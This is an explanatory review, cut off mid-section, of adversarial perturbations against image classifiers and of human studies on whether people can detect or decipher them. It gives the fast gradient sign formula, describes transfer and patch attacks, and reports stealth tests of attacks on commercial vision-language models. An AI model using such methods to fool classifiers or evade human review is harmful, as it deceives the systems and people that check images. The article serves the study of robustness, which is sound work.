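# Can people see adversarial perturbations? Pixel-level noise, drawn strokes and the shapes in them

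## What an adversarial perturbation is, and what it means to see one

An adversarial perturbation is a change someone makes to an image to cause a machine classifier to give a wrong output. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example. Most perturbations in the literature are pixel-level, meaning the attacker can change each pixel separately, usually by a small amount. To most people, the result looks like the original photograph, or like the original with some grain in it. Fewer studies use stroke-based perturbations, which add a few lines or curves that a person can copy with a pen. It is hard to say whether people can see these changes, because "see" can mean at least four different things, and researchers have sometimes tested one and reported another.

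### From pixels to a wrong label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale the values to between 0 and 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the standard account, in which the list passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest score as the label.

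Training sets the weights. A loss function J(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with weights θ does on an image x whose correct label is y, and the training procedure computes the gradient of that loss, meaning how much it would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly. It then moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker can use the same calculus the other way round: hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and move the pixels so that the loss rises. The simplest version takes a single step:

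x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only whether each entry in the gradient is positive or negative, so every value in the image goes up or down by the same amount, ε. This amount is the perturbation budget, the most any one value may change.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this recipe as the fast gradient sign method and illustrated it with a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, labelled the original "panda" with a score of 57.7%. After one step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the image "gibbon" with a score of 99.3%. The pair became the field's standard example, but it is a poor guide to visibility. Goodfellow later explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the step was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image used for publication, and that the change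 existed only in the higher-precision numbers the network received. By that account, the two published pandas are identical. Later studies with human viewers commonly use budgets of 8/255 or 16/255, which is eight or sixteen steps on the scale of an ordinary image file.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small steps matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the average size of a weight is m. Changing every value by ε in the worst direction then shifts the score by ε·m·n. With 150,528 values, a step of 8/255 and an average weight size of only 0.001, the shift is about 4.7, and softmax turns a lead of 4.7 over a rival class into odds of more than 100 to 1. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by only about 0.01 if the weights are all equally large, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. Real networks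 are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the method to work.

The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also describes targeted attacks, in which the attacker replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that label. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and clip the total perturbation back to the budget.

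The phenomenon is slightly older than the recipe. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label of their choice. They used this method to get AlexNet to label a variety of photographs "ostrich". Their experiments with handwritten digits show how much legibility can differ between people and machines. A classifier still got 51% of the digits right when heavy random noise had made them hardly readable, but it got none right after adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large, which left the digits easy to read. Security researchers had arrived at similar attacks from work on a different problem. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared earlier in 2013, used gradients to get malicious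 PDF files past malware detectors, with handwritten digits as a toy illustration.

All of this assumes that the attacker has the model's weights, which is called white-box access. An attacker without them can still rely on transfer, which is when a perturbation made for one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues fed digits perturbed against one model to five others, whose error rates ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. Transfer improves greatly when the attack targets several models at once. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, reproduces results by Liu and colleagues in which images built against four networks reduced a fifth network's accuracy to 6% or less. Those changes were large, though, with a root-mean-square average of about 17 steps on the 0–255 scale.

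Adding adversarial examples to the training data can produce a robust model, meaning one whose output changes less under small perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut a digit classifier's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports, in its survey of earlier findings, that perturbations computed on robust models make more sense to people.

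### Measuring the size of a change

Nearly all attack papers measure how much an image has changed with a norm, which reduces a long list of changes to one length. Three norms are common. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that changed. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of ε is a limit on L∞.

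None of these norms measures what people see. The L2 norm, for example, can be the same for a slight change to every pixel as for a black line. If every value in the 224 × 224 colour image changes by 8/255, the L2 norm of the change is √(150,528 × (8/255)²), or about 12.2. Turning 200 mid-grey pixels in the same image black, enough for a line 1.5 pixels wide and about 133 long, lowers three values per pixel by 0.5. The norm of that change is √(600 × 0.5²), which is also about 12.2.

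| | Every value changed by 8/255 | 200 mid-grey pixels turned black |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels changed | 100% | 0.4% |
| L0 | 50,176 | 200 |
| L2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| L∞ | 0.031 | 0.5 |

These two changes have the same L2 norm, but one is a black line across a grey patch, which anyone can see, and the other is faint. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers compared original portraits side by side with versions perturbed at a budget of 8/255, and failed to pick out the perturbed one in about four out of ten pairs.

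The L∞ norm does distinguish these two, but it misses other differences. Adding 8/255 to every value makes a picture slightly brighter. Adding it to half the values and subtracting it from the rest, in a fine random pattern, makes the picture grainy. Ignoring clipping, all three norms are the same for both changes, but there is no reason to expect people to notice them equally easily. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tests this kind of comparison experimentally. Participants start from one image and increase a change in one direction until they can just notice it, then do the same in another direction. If human vision worked by a given norm, the two changes would have the same length in that norm. The paper concludes that people probably use none of the common norms.

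Mismatches occur in the other direction too. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation of a photograph produces a very large norm but is almost impossible to notice. Goodfellow compared handwritten digits and found a 4 and a 9 that were 2.83 apart in L2, while a 4 and a noisy copy of it were 4.8 apart.

The people who built the attacks were mostly aware of this. Carlini and Wagner conceded that no distance metric perfectly measures similarity as people perceive it, and used the norms because everyone else did. According to Goodfellow, the budget exists to guarantee that the correct label stays the same, so that researchers can score a model without paying people to relabel every image. He called it a misconception that the budget is meant to keep changes imperceptible. A budget of 8/255 is therefore a benchmark rule,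 and researchers have to measure separately whether people can see changes within it.

### Four things "seeing" can mean

A perturbation is *visible* if people can tell a changed image from an unchanged one better than chance. Detection tests measure this in different ways. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants sorted 50 images, half of them perturbed, into "perturbed" and "clean". In *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for such studies, participants rate each image on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". The tests must include unchanged images, because otherwise a viewer who called every image perturbed would get a perfect score. The black line in the example above would count as visible in any of these tests.

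A perturbation is *recognisable* if people can name what the pattern depicts, or which label the machine gave, more often than chance. Experimenters check this with a labelling test. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a computer had assigned to an image. Participants guessed well above chance for most of the images, according to the summary in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020).

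A pattern can be visible without being recognisable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear model to tell 3s from 7s and computed the most damaging perturbation at a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the full scale. It covered the digits in a plainly visible grey mottle and raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Yet the researchers judged the pattern "not readily recognizable to a human observer" as having anything to do with 3s and 7s, though they did not test this on anyone.

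An attacker can even control how much the altered image resembles the target class. Biggio and colleagues changed a handwritten 3 so that a classifier would take it for a 7. Their plain attack produced an image that looked only slightly like a 7. When they added a term that rewarded similarity to real 7s, the image looked like a mixture of the two digits. The classifier failed in both cases, so no one could have predicted from its failure alone how much the image would look like a 7.

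A perturbation is *influential* if it shifts people's own judgements of the image, whether or not they notice it. In an influence test, the experimenter asks what is in the picture, says nothing about machines or tampering, and compares answers for perturbed and control images. A perturbation can be recognisable without being influential, as when someone sees a frog in the noise over a photograph of a lorry but still says the picture shows a lorry.

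*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) found that perturbations built to transfer across many models shifted people's choices when the images were shown very briefly. Earlier, people were expected to be immune. Goodfellow argued that because adversarial examples transfer between models, they would be optical illusions for us if our brains made the same kind of mistake, and they evidently are not. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on casual viewing of images that nobody had designed to affect people.

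A perturbation is *explanatory* if its pattern yields a rule in words that predicts the model's errors on new images. An invented example is "two upright strokes above an animal's head make the model answer *rabbit*". To test the rule, the experimenter draws the strokes on photographs that were not used to find it and checks whether the predicted error occurs more often than with arbitrary strokes of the same size. Showing that a perturbation influences people does not provide such a rule. If volunteers choose "cat" a little more often when a perturbation is present, the experimenter knows that something in it affects people, but still cannot say what that is or predict when the model will next make an error.

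*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) shows how easily these claims are confused. The attack changed few pixels, 32 out of 784 on average, but pushed each one to full brightness, which left specks on handwritten digits. The researchers asked 349 people, recruited online, whether each sample was a digit and, if so, which one. Participants correctly named 95.3% of the untouched digits and about 90% of those with moderate distortion. From this the paper concludes that humans "cannot perceive the perturbation". But nobody asked the participants whether they noticed any specks, and people can read a digit despite specks they clearly see. The results show only that the specks had little influence on how people read the digits, lowering accuracy by perhaps five percentage points.

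### The usual contrast, as a hypothesis

A common view of the field is that adversarial noise is invisible and meaningless, while drawn strokes are visible and meaningful. The claim about noise traces back to Szegedy and colleagues, who called their perturbations imperceptible after looking at them and ran no test with other viewers. *Adversarial Doodles* (2023) states the claim about strokes most clearly. It presents attacks that people can draw by hand and says they give "describable insights" into how the classifier works. This view is best treated as a hypothesis, because it combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

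Each part is open to doubt. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) describes the noise from norm-based attacks as "very obvious to human perception", although that description favours the rival method the paper proposes. The noise may also have meaning. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), averaging the perturbations from many networks brought out frog-like shapes. People can also miss a change confined to one small region. In *IAP* (2025), 28 participants with a background in machine learning compared clean images with images that carried a local adversarial patch. They detected patches from an older method 94.5% of the time and patches from the new one 4.2% of the time. A black pen line is more likely to be visible than either noise or a patch. But a line that is easy to see may not mean anything to the viewer or show anything about the model, and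 finding out takes a labelling test and a rule test.

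## Detection tests: when people notice pixel-level changes

The simplest way to test whether people can see a perturbation is to show them images and ask which ones have been altered. Several groups have done this with pixel-level perturbations, and their results appear to conflict. At a budget of 8/255, participants in one recent survey identified more than 80% of the perturbed images, while participants in another identified 27.4%. The changes may have been easier to see in the first survey, or its participants may have been more willing to answer "perturbed". To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know how often people flag unaltered images, which some studies don't measure.

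### Two surveys of single images

For *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person first saw two example pairs of an untouched and a perturbed image, one with a perturbation of 8/255 and then one with 1/255, which warned them that the task could be hard. They then judged whether each of 50 bird images was perturbed. These were ten photographs, each shown untouched and perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The perturbations came from attacks on one of two standard image classifiers, ResNet50 or DenseNet121.

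Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations. They identified a majority at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations as large as 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful attacks, and that smaller ones are more dangerous. Their classifier tests strongly support the second point. At 1/255, a standard set of attacks cut an ordinary ResNet50's accuracy on the bird photographs from 73.7% to 0.15%. An attacker who has the weights of an undefended model therefore gains almost nothing by making perturbations large enough for people to see.

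The first point needs more caution, because the design helped the participants. They knew what the noise looked like, and they could compare versions of the same bird from memory. Four out of five images were perturbed, so answering "perturbed" when in doubt also improved their chances of being right.

Participants had less help in the second survey, from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. The paper's attack is designed to mislead commercial models that answer questions about pictures. Ten groups of participants sorted images, exactly half of which were perturbed, at either 16/255 or 8/255. They flagged 42% of the perturbed images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The researchers take the first figure to mean that 58% of their images pass a human check even when people are looking for perturbations.

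### Hits, false alarms and d′

The hit rate is the share of perturbed images that people call perturbed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of untouched images that they call perturbed. A hit rate of 42% is evidence of detection only if the false-alarm rate is lower, because someone who flagged 42% of all images at random would score about 42% on both.

The participants in the second survey were not guessing in this way, and seldom flagged an image unless they were fairly sure. Their false-alarm rate, the share of untouched images they flagged, was 2% in the 16/255 test and 6.9% in the 8/255 test.

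Psychologists combine the two rates with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that every image gives the viewer some impression of having been altered, and that this impression varies from image to image even when nobody has altered anything. The impressions from untouched images form a bell curve, and a perturbation shifts that curve upwards. The viewer flags an image when the impression exceeds a threshold, which can be strict or loose. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the size of the shift in standard deviations:

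d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell the two kinds of image apart at all. The published averages give these values:

| Budget | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Hit rate with a neutral threshold |
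|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | −0.60 − (−1.48) = 0.88 | 67% |
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | −0.20 − (−2.05) = 1.85 | 82% |

The last column shows how viewers with the same sensitivity would do if they put their threshold midway between the two curves, where they miss perturbed images as often as they flag untouched ones. At 16/255 they would catch about four in five perturbed images and wrongly flag 18% of the untouched ones. Many of the perturbed images that passed as untouched therefore did so because participants were cautious, even though the change was visible. These values are rough because they come from group averages and a false-alarm rate of 2% reflects very few mistakes. If that rate were one standard deviation higher, at 3.6%, d′ at 16/255 would be 1.6.

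Participants also flagged untouched images (false alarms) more than three times as often in the 8/255 test, even though the budget makes no difference to those images. Presumably they lowered their thresholds because they had fainter changes to look for. This limited the drop in the hit rate, which fell by about a third between the two budgets while d′ fell by half.

However, the perturbed birds really were easier to pick out, and a looser threshold cannot explain the gap between the two surveys. With a d′ of 0.88, viewers reach a hit rate of 80% only if they also flag about 48% of untouched images. Redgrave and Czajka's participants almost always missed perturbations at 1/255, so they can hardly have flagged half of the untouched images. Even if they had flagged 20% of them, which would be surprisingly high, their d′ at 8/255 would be about 1.7.

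Better designs, such as the five-point scale in *SCOOTER*, can make results less dependent on the threshold. An analyst can count only "definitely modified" as a flag, then also count the next answer on the scale, and so on, to get a hit rate and a false-alarm rate at each of several thresholds. The software assigns images at random, so participants do not necessarily see both versions of a photograph. Six additional items check attention, some with obviously modified images and others with an instruction to choose a particular answer. These checks matter because random clicking pushes d′ towards 0 and makes an attack look stealthier than it is.

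### Comparing two images

Other experiments show the original and the perturbed image together or in quick succession. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* tests perturbations meant to stop image generators from learning someone's face. In its experiment, 26 volunteers saw 30 pairs of portraits at each perturbation budget and could choose the first image, the second, or "both images are the same". They picked the perturbed image in 35% of trials at a budget of 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

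The score of 35% does not establish that the volunteers were guessing, although the researchers call it identical to chance because there were three answers. No pair was identical, so "the same" was never correct, and the score from pure guessing depends on how often people chose it. If the volunteers answered "the same" in 30% of trials and guessed in the rest, they would pick the right image in 35% of trials and the wrong one in 35%, without having seen any difference. If they answered "the same" in 60% of trials and picked the right image in 35%, they would pick the wrong one in only 5%, so they would be right in seven of every eight trials where they picked an image. Both cases give the reported error rate of 65%, because "the same" counts as an error.

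The larger budgets do not have this problem. At 8/255, right picks would outnumber wrong ones by about three to two even if every error had been a wrong pick, so the volunteers saw some difference. But the test included no identical pairs, so we can't tell how often they would have reported a perturbation that was not there.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) did include identical pairs. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and another image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same or different. The study covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs. Participants called 4.1% of the identical pairs "different". For pixel-level perturbations, they called 7% of the pairs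 different when the limit ε was 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255.

The detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by about 3 percentage points at 2/255, 7 at 4/255 and 35 at 8/255. Doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 increased this excess far more than doubling it from 2/255 to 4/255, as one would expect if many of the changes became visible somewhere between 4/255 and 8/255. The d′ formula above does not apply directly, because a viewer who compares two images must weigh two uncertain impressions, so the same rates imply a higher sensitivity.

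The rates in this study may not apply to perturbations made against ordinary classifiers, because Laidlaw and colleagues made each perturbation against a classifier they had trained to resist that kind of attack. Perturbations against robust models tend to have more structure than those against ordinary ones, so people may notice the two kinds at different rates.

### Why ε predicts visibility poorly

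A second experiment in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* suggests that perturbations with the same ε can differ greatly in how noticeable they are. Ten participants each saw 40 perturbed images, ten from each of four attacks, all at ε = 16/255. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants selected 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2, the researchers' own method.

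All 40 images were perturbed and the percentages had to average 50%, so they only rank the attacks against each other. A low figure for one attack may just mean that the others looked worse, so the experiment does not show that people overlook 68% of M-Attack-V2 images. But if ε determined visibility, all four attacks would have come out near 50%.

How visible a change is also depends on the photograph. A change of eight steps shows up as grain on a clear sky or a blurred background, but in gravel or plumage it is hidden by the variation already there. Vision scientists call this masking. A pixel-level attack can cover the whole image, so a viewer needs only one smooth patch to notice it. None of the detection studies described here reports its results by image region, so we don't know how much masking contributes to the differences between the studies.

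Visibility also depends on how fine the pattern is. Human vision is most sensitive to patterns that repeat roughly two to five times per degree of visual angle, and much less sensitive to finer ones. On a typical desktop monitor viewed from 60 centimetres, a 224-pixel photograph is about 6 centimetres wide, and a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next repeats about 20 times per degree. Blotches eight pixels wide repeat about 2.5 times per degree, close to the peak of sensitivity. The same ε can therefore produce faint dust or obvious mottling. Enlarging the picture fourfold reduces the pixel-to-pixel pattern to about five repeats per degree, so people can miss a perturbation at normal size but see it when they zoom in. This happened with the portrait study's own images at budgets above 8/255.

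At 8/255, single images produced both the highest detection rate (over 80%) and the lowest (27.4%), with the two pair studies in between. Differences in attacks, photographs and instructions must have outweighed whatever advantage the pairs gave. Viewers can compare two images directly when they are side by side, but with a single image they have to judge how the photograph ought to look. When images appear in succession, the blank between them should also matter, because without it the altered pixels would flicker at the switch.

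The researchers warned participants in all of these experiments. In *IAP*, the study of local patches, 82% of the participants were familiar with adversarial examples. They still missed nearly all of the new method's patches, so knowing about attacks does not guarantee that people will spot one. Warnings can also produce false alarms. A few participants in that study called both images in a pair adversarial although one was clean, which the researchers attributed to suspicion building up over repeated comparisons.

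### LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance

The usual norms approximate human perception poorly, as Sharif, Bauer and Reiter reported in 2018 from a study with human viewers, so researchers have looked for a closer measure. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares a neural network's responses to two images instead of comparing their pixels.

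The calculation starts by passing both images through an image classifier and recording the outputs of its internal layers. At each position in a layer, the network produces a list of numbers, one for each feature it has learned to detect. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, so that only the mix of features counts and not their overall strength. It then divides each layer's numbers by the square root of the number of positions, which stops large layers from dominating, and joins everything into one long list, φ(x). The distance between two images is the ordinary distance between their lists:

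d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Zhang and colleagues also fitted weights to human similarity judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues used the version without the fitted weights, which works nearly as well and doesn't require those judgements.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS by comparing each attack's average LPIPS distance with the share of pairs that participants in their Mechanical Turk study called different. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet as the network, and even a network with random weights did better than the L2 norm. This is strong evidence that LPIPS can rank attacks by visibility, especially because some of the attacks shift colours or bend shapes slightly instead of adding noise.

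The correlation is between averages, though. Averaging over hundreds of judgements removes most of the variation between images and between people, so the 0.94 for attacks is weak evidence of how well LPIPS predicts whether someone will notice a change in a particular photograph.

The study's results also show that a limit on LPIPS does not determine how visible an attack is. Two of the attacks, both by Laidlaw and colleagues, work within such a limit. With the limit at 0.5, participants called 9% of the pairs different for Perceptual PGD and 27% for the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack. Part of the gap may arise because Perceptual PGD does not always use its full allowance, but the same is true of attacks limited by ε. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the Lagrangian attack as imperceptible at the strength that defeats their most robust classifier. That description is too generous, because their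 participants called 27% of those pairs different, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs.

LPIPS values also depend on the network that computes them. Laidlaw and colleagues note that AlexNet gives distances about twice as large as ResNet-50 does, so a threshold from a study that uses one network cannot simply be applied in a study that uses the other. *RAID* (2025), a collection of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports average LPIPS distances of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. Its documentation warns that a low value indicates low measured distortion but does not show that people cannot see the change. At 8/255 the standard deviation is 0.07, almost as large as the mean, so the same budget distorts some images several times as much as others.

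### How far "imperceptible" is true

The results below come from the four studies of whole-image perturbations that reported each budget separately. The percentages are the shares of perturbed images or pairs that participants identified as perturbed.

| Study | Display | 1/255 or 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | single image | almost always missed (1/255) | a majority | over 80% | not tested | low, by inference |
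| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | single image | not tested | not tested | 27.4% | 42% | 6.9% and 2% |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* | side by side | not tested | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% | not measured |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | in succession | 7% (2/255) | 11% | 39% | not tested | 4.1% |

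Changes of 1/255 and 2/255 are nearly imperceptible. People called altered pairs different slightly more often than identical pairs, so a few of the changes were probably visible. The evidence conflicts at 4/255. Participants who had seen examples of the noise noticed it in most of the altered bird photographs, while participants who had one second per image reported differences in altered pairs only slightly more often than in identical pairs.

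"Imperceptible" is the wrong word for perturbations of 8/255 when people are looking for them. All four studies found some ability to detect the changes, and the lowest d′, 0.88, is well above zero. At 16/255 the word is wrong by a wide margin, even for an attack that participants flagged less than half the time. Researchers who call perturbations of this size imperceptible are usually making the weaker claim that the picture still looks like a normal photograph of the same thing.

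The teams also had a stake in the results. Three of the four were testing their own attacks and had reason to hope for low detection rates. Redgrave and Czajka were proposing a defence that helps most at small budgets, so it suited them to find that large-budget perturbations are easy to spot. These interests are a reason to give more weight to results with a measured false-alarm rate than to a bare percentage, though they don't make the figures wrong.

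All of these figures come from people who knew that some images might be altered. Someone scrolling through photographs for another purpose would probably notice less, and a change at 8/255 could often go unnoticed even though it is perceptible. None of these studies tested this, which would require giving people an unrelated task with the images and asking only afterwards whether anything had looked odd.

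## Labelling tests: whether people can guess what the machine saw

Detection tests don't measure whether people can recognise anything in the changes they notice. For *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone ran eight labelling tests with 1,800 participants and five sets of images, and people did better than chance in every test. Other researchers have since reanalysed the data and run their own experiments, and they dispute how much people can decipher.

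### The task and the images

Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that names what is in pictures but sometimes "gives surprising answers". Participants had to "think like a machine" and guess its answer. In most of the experiments, they saw one image at a time and chose between the machine's label and one or more wrong labels, called foils. The researchers excluded people who quit early or whose median response time was under a second, which left 1,595 participants.

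Two of the five sets consist of "fooling images", which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) introduced in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. An evolutionary algorithm creates these images from scratch instead of altering a photograph. It makes random changes to a population of images, runs a classifier on the results and keeps the highest-scoring image for each label. In one version, called direct encoding, every pixel changes independently, and the result looks like colourful television static. In the other, called indirect encoding, the algorithm evolves a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. Neighbouring pixels then vary together, which produces stripes, curves and repeated shapes.

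Patterned images fooled AlexNet much better than static did. The median score for the intended label was 88% for patterned images and 22% for static, although static images reached 99% for 45 of the 1,000 labels. Nguyen and colleagues described their fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they didn't test this on viewers. They also acknowledged that in many of the patterned images, people who know the label can begin to see why the network assigned it. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combines the orange of a starfish with the blue of water. The algorithm only has to find features that set a class apart from the others, so it doesn't have to draw the whole object.

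The other three sets are the speckled digits by Papernot and colleagues, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer renderings of 3D objects with a misleading surface texture. None of the five sets contains faint noise spread over a whole photograph, which most detection studies use, so the results don't show whether people can decipher a typical perturbation of 8/255. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the well-known panda image, even if "gibbon" were one of the labels offered.

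### How much people agreed with the machine

The table combines two sets of figures. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants and how many images showed agreement above chance, and gave the average rate of agreement only for Experiment 1. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated the average for each of the eight experiments from the public data.

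| Experiment | Images | Choice | Chance | Mean agreement | Participants above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 patterned | machine's label or a random foil | 50% | 74.2% | 98% | 94% |
| 2 | the same 48 | machine's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% | 71% |
| 3a | the same 48 | all 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% | 79% |
| 3b | the same 48 | all 48 labels, asked "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% | 81% |
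| 4 | 8 static | which image fits the label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% | 100% |
| 5 | 100 altered digits | nine other digits | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% | 73% |
| 6 | 22 photographs with a noise patch | machine's label or a random foil | 50% | 73.5% | 87% | 100% |
| 7 | 106 3D objects | machine's label or a random foil | 50% | 59.6% | 83% | 78% |

The last two columns look far more impressive than the mean agreement because they count any score even slightly above chance. In Experiment 3a, guessing would produce an average of one match in 48, so two matches were enough for a participant to count. The method also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would qualify under this rule. The actual figure was 88%, so the effect is real, but none of the 335 participants in Experiments 3a and 3b matched the machine on even half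 of the images.

*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post with published code, errs in the other direction. It counts participants only if their own scores are statistically distinguishable from chance, which cuts the figure for Experiment 2 from 91% to 31.3%. With 48 two-way choices, a participant needs 32 matches to pass this test. If every participant had the same underlying agreement rate of 61%, only about a quarter would pass, and if everyone were guessing, about 1.5% would. So 31.3% is roughly what one would expect if nearly everyone had a little ability. For Experiments 4 to 7, the code uses an even stricter 99% confidence interval, although the text describes a 95% one.

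Mean agreement is the most useful of these measures, and it falls quickly as the choice gets harder. A random foil can be easy to reject. Zhou and Firestone gave the example of an orange-yellow blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel", a label people might prefer to "pinwheel" simply because of the colour. In Experiment 2 they therefore used the network's second-ranked label as the foil, which for the blob was "pretzel". Agreement fell from 74% to 62%. With all 48 labels to choose from, it was 10%, about five times chance.

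Agreement also varied widely between images. Dujmović and colleagues found that a few, such as one labelled "chainlink fence", look like the thing named. Others share a broad feature with it, such as the repeated rectangles in "computer keyboard". The same researchers put agreement at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images in Experiment 3. Zhou and Firestone counted only about ten that failed to exceed chance, so the 21 must include some that were slightly but not reliably above it. Even so, the answer people chose most often differed from the machine's label for three-quarters of the images.

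Experiment 3b removed the machine from the instructions and asked participants what they would call each image themselves. The results hardly changed. Zhou and Firestone inferred that people's own labelling agrees with the machine's to some degree. The data also fit a more modest reading, given in the blog post, that participants may have been describing what they saw all along, without reasoning about the machine.

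### Static, digits, patches and objects

For the static images, Zhou and Firestone reversed the task. Participants saw all eight images at once, along with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked the image that best fitted the label. They matched the machine 29% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. The images look like pure noise at first, but on close inspection many have a small object-like blob near the centre.

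Agreement rose during the session, from roughly a quarter of answers on the first trial to over a third on the last. Zhou and Firestone saw this as a practice effect and suggested that training might help people decipher such images. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* offers another explanation, that participants could rule out images they had already matched to a label. Elimination could explain the rise, but it could not produce above-chance agreement on its own. Someone who guessed at random and never picked the same image twice would still have a one-in-eight chance of being right on every trial, and participants started at about twice that rate.

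Participants in the study by Papernot and colleagues read the altered digits and usually got them right. Their accuracy fell to 71% only when the attack had changed more than 14.29% of the pixels. Zhou and Firestone asked a different question about the same kind of image. They took 100 of these digits, with up to about 14% of the pixels changed, and asked participants which digit, other than the original, the machine had seen. Participants matched the machine's answer 16% of the time, against 11% by chance.

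The two results are compatible because Papernot and colleagues measured what people take the image to be, while Zhou and Firestone measured what else people think it resembles. Someone can read a speckled 4 as a 4 without hesitation and still slightly prefer one particular digit when pressed for a second answer.

Even the resemblance was weak. The blog post shows that participants answered "8" far more often than any other digit, whatever label the machine had given. If the targets were equally common, answering "8" every time would match the machine on only about a tenth of the images, so this habit doesn't account for the full 16%. But it suggests that most people were not picking out a particular digit from the specks. The attack may have encouraged the habit, because its main version only adds bright pixels, which tend to make a digit look like an 8 when they fill its gaps. Papernot and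 colleagues found that 8 was also one of the easiest labels to induce in the classifier, while 1 and 7 were the hardest.

The corner patches came from an attack called LaVAN, which replaces a small region of the photograph with noise, usually away from the main object (*Local Gradients Smoothing*, 2018). In *LaVAN* (2018), Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg tested patches of 42 by 42 pixels on photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, covering about 2% of the area. The attack made the classifier give the chosen label with the desired confidence in 79% of the cases tried. The patches in those tests used values outside the range of valid pixels, so a screen can show them only after rescaling.

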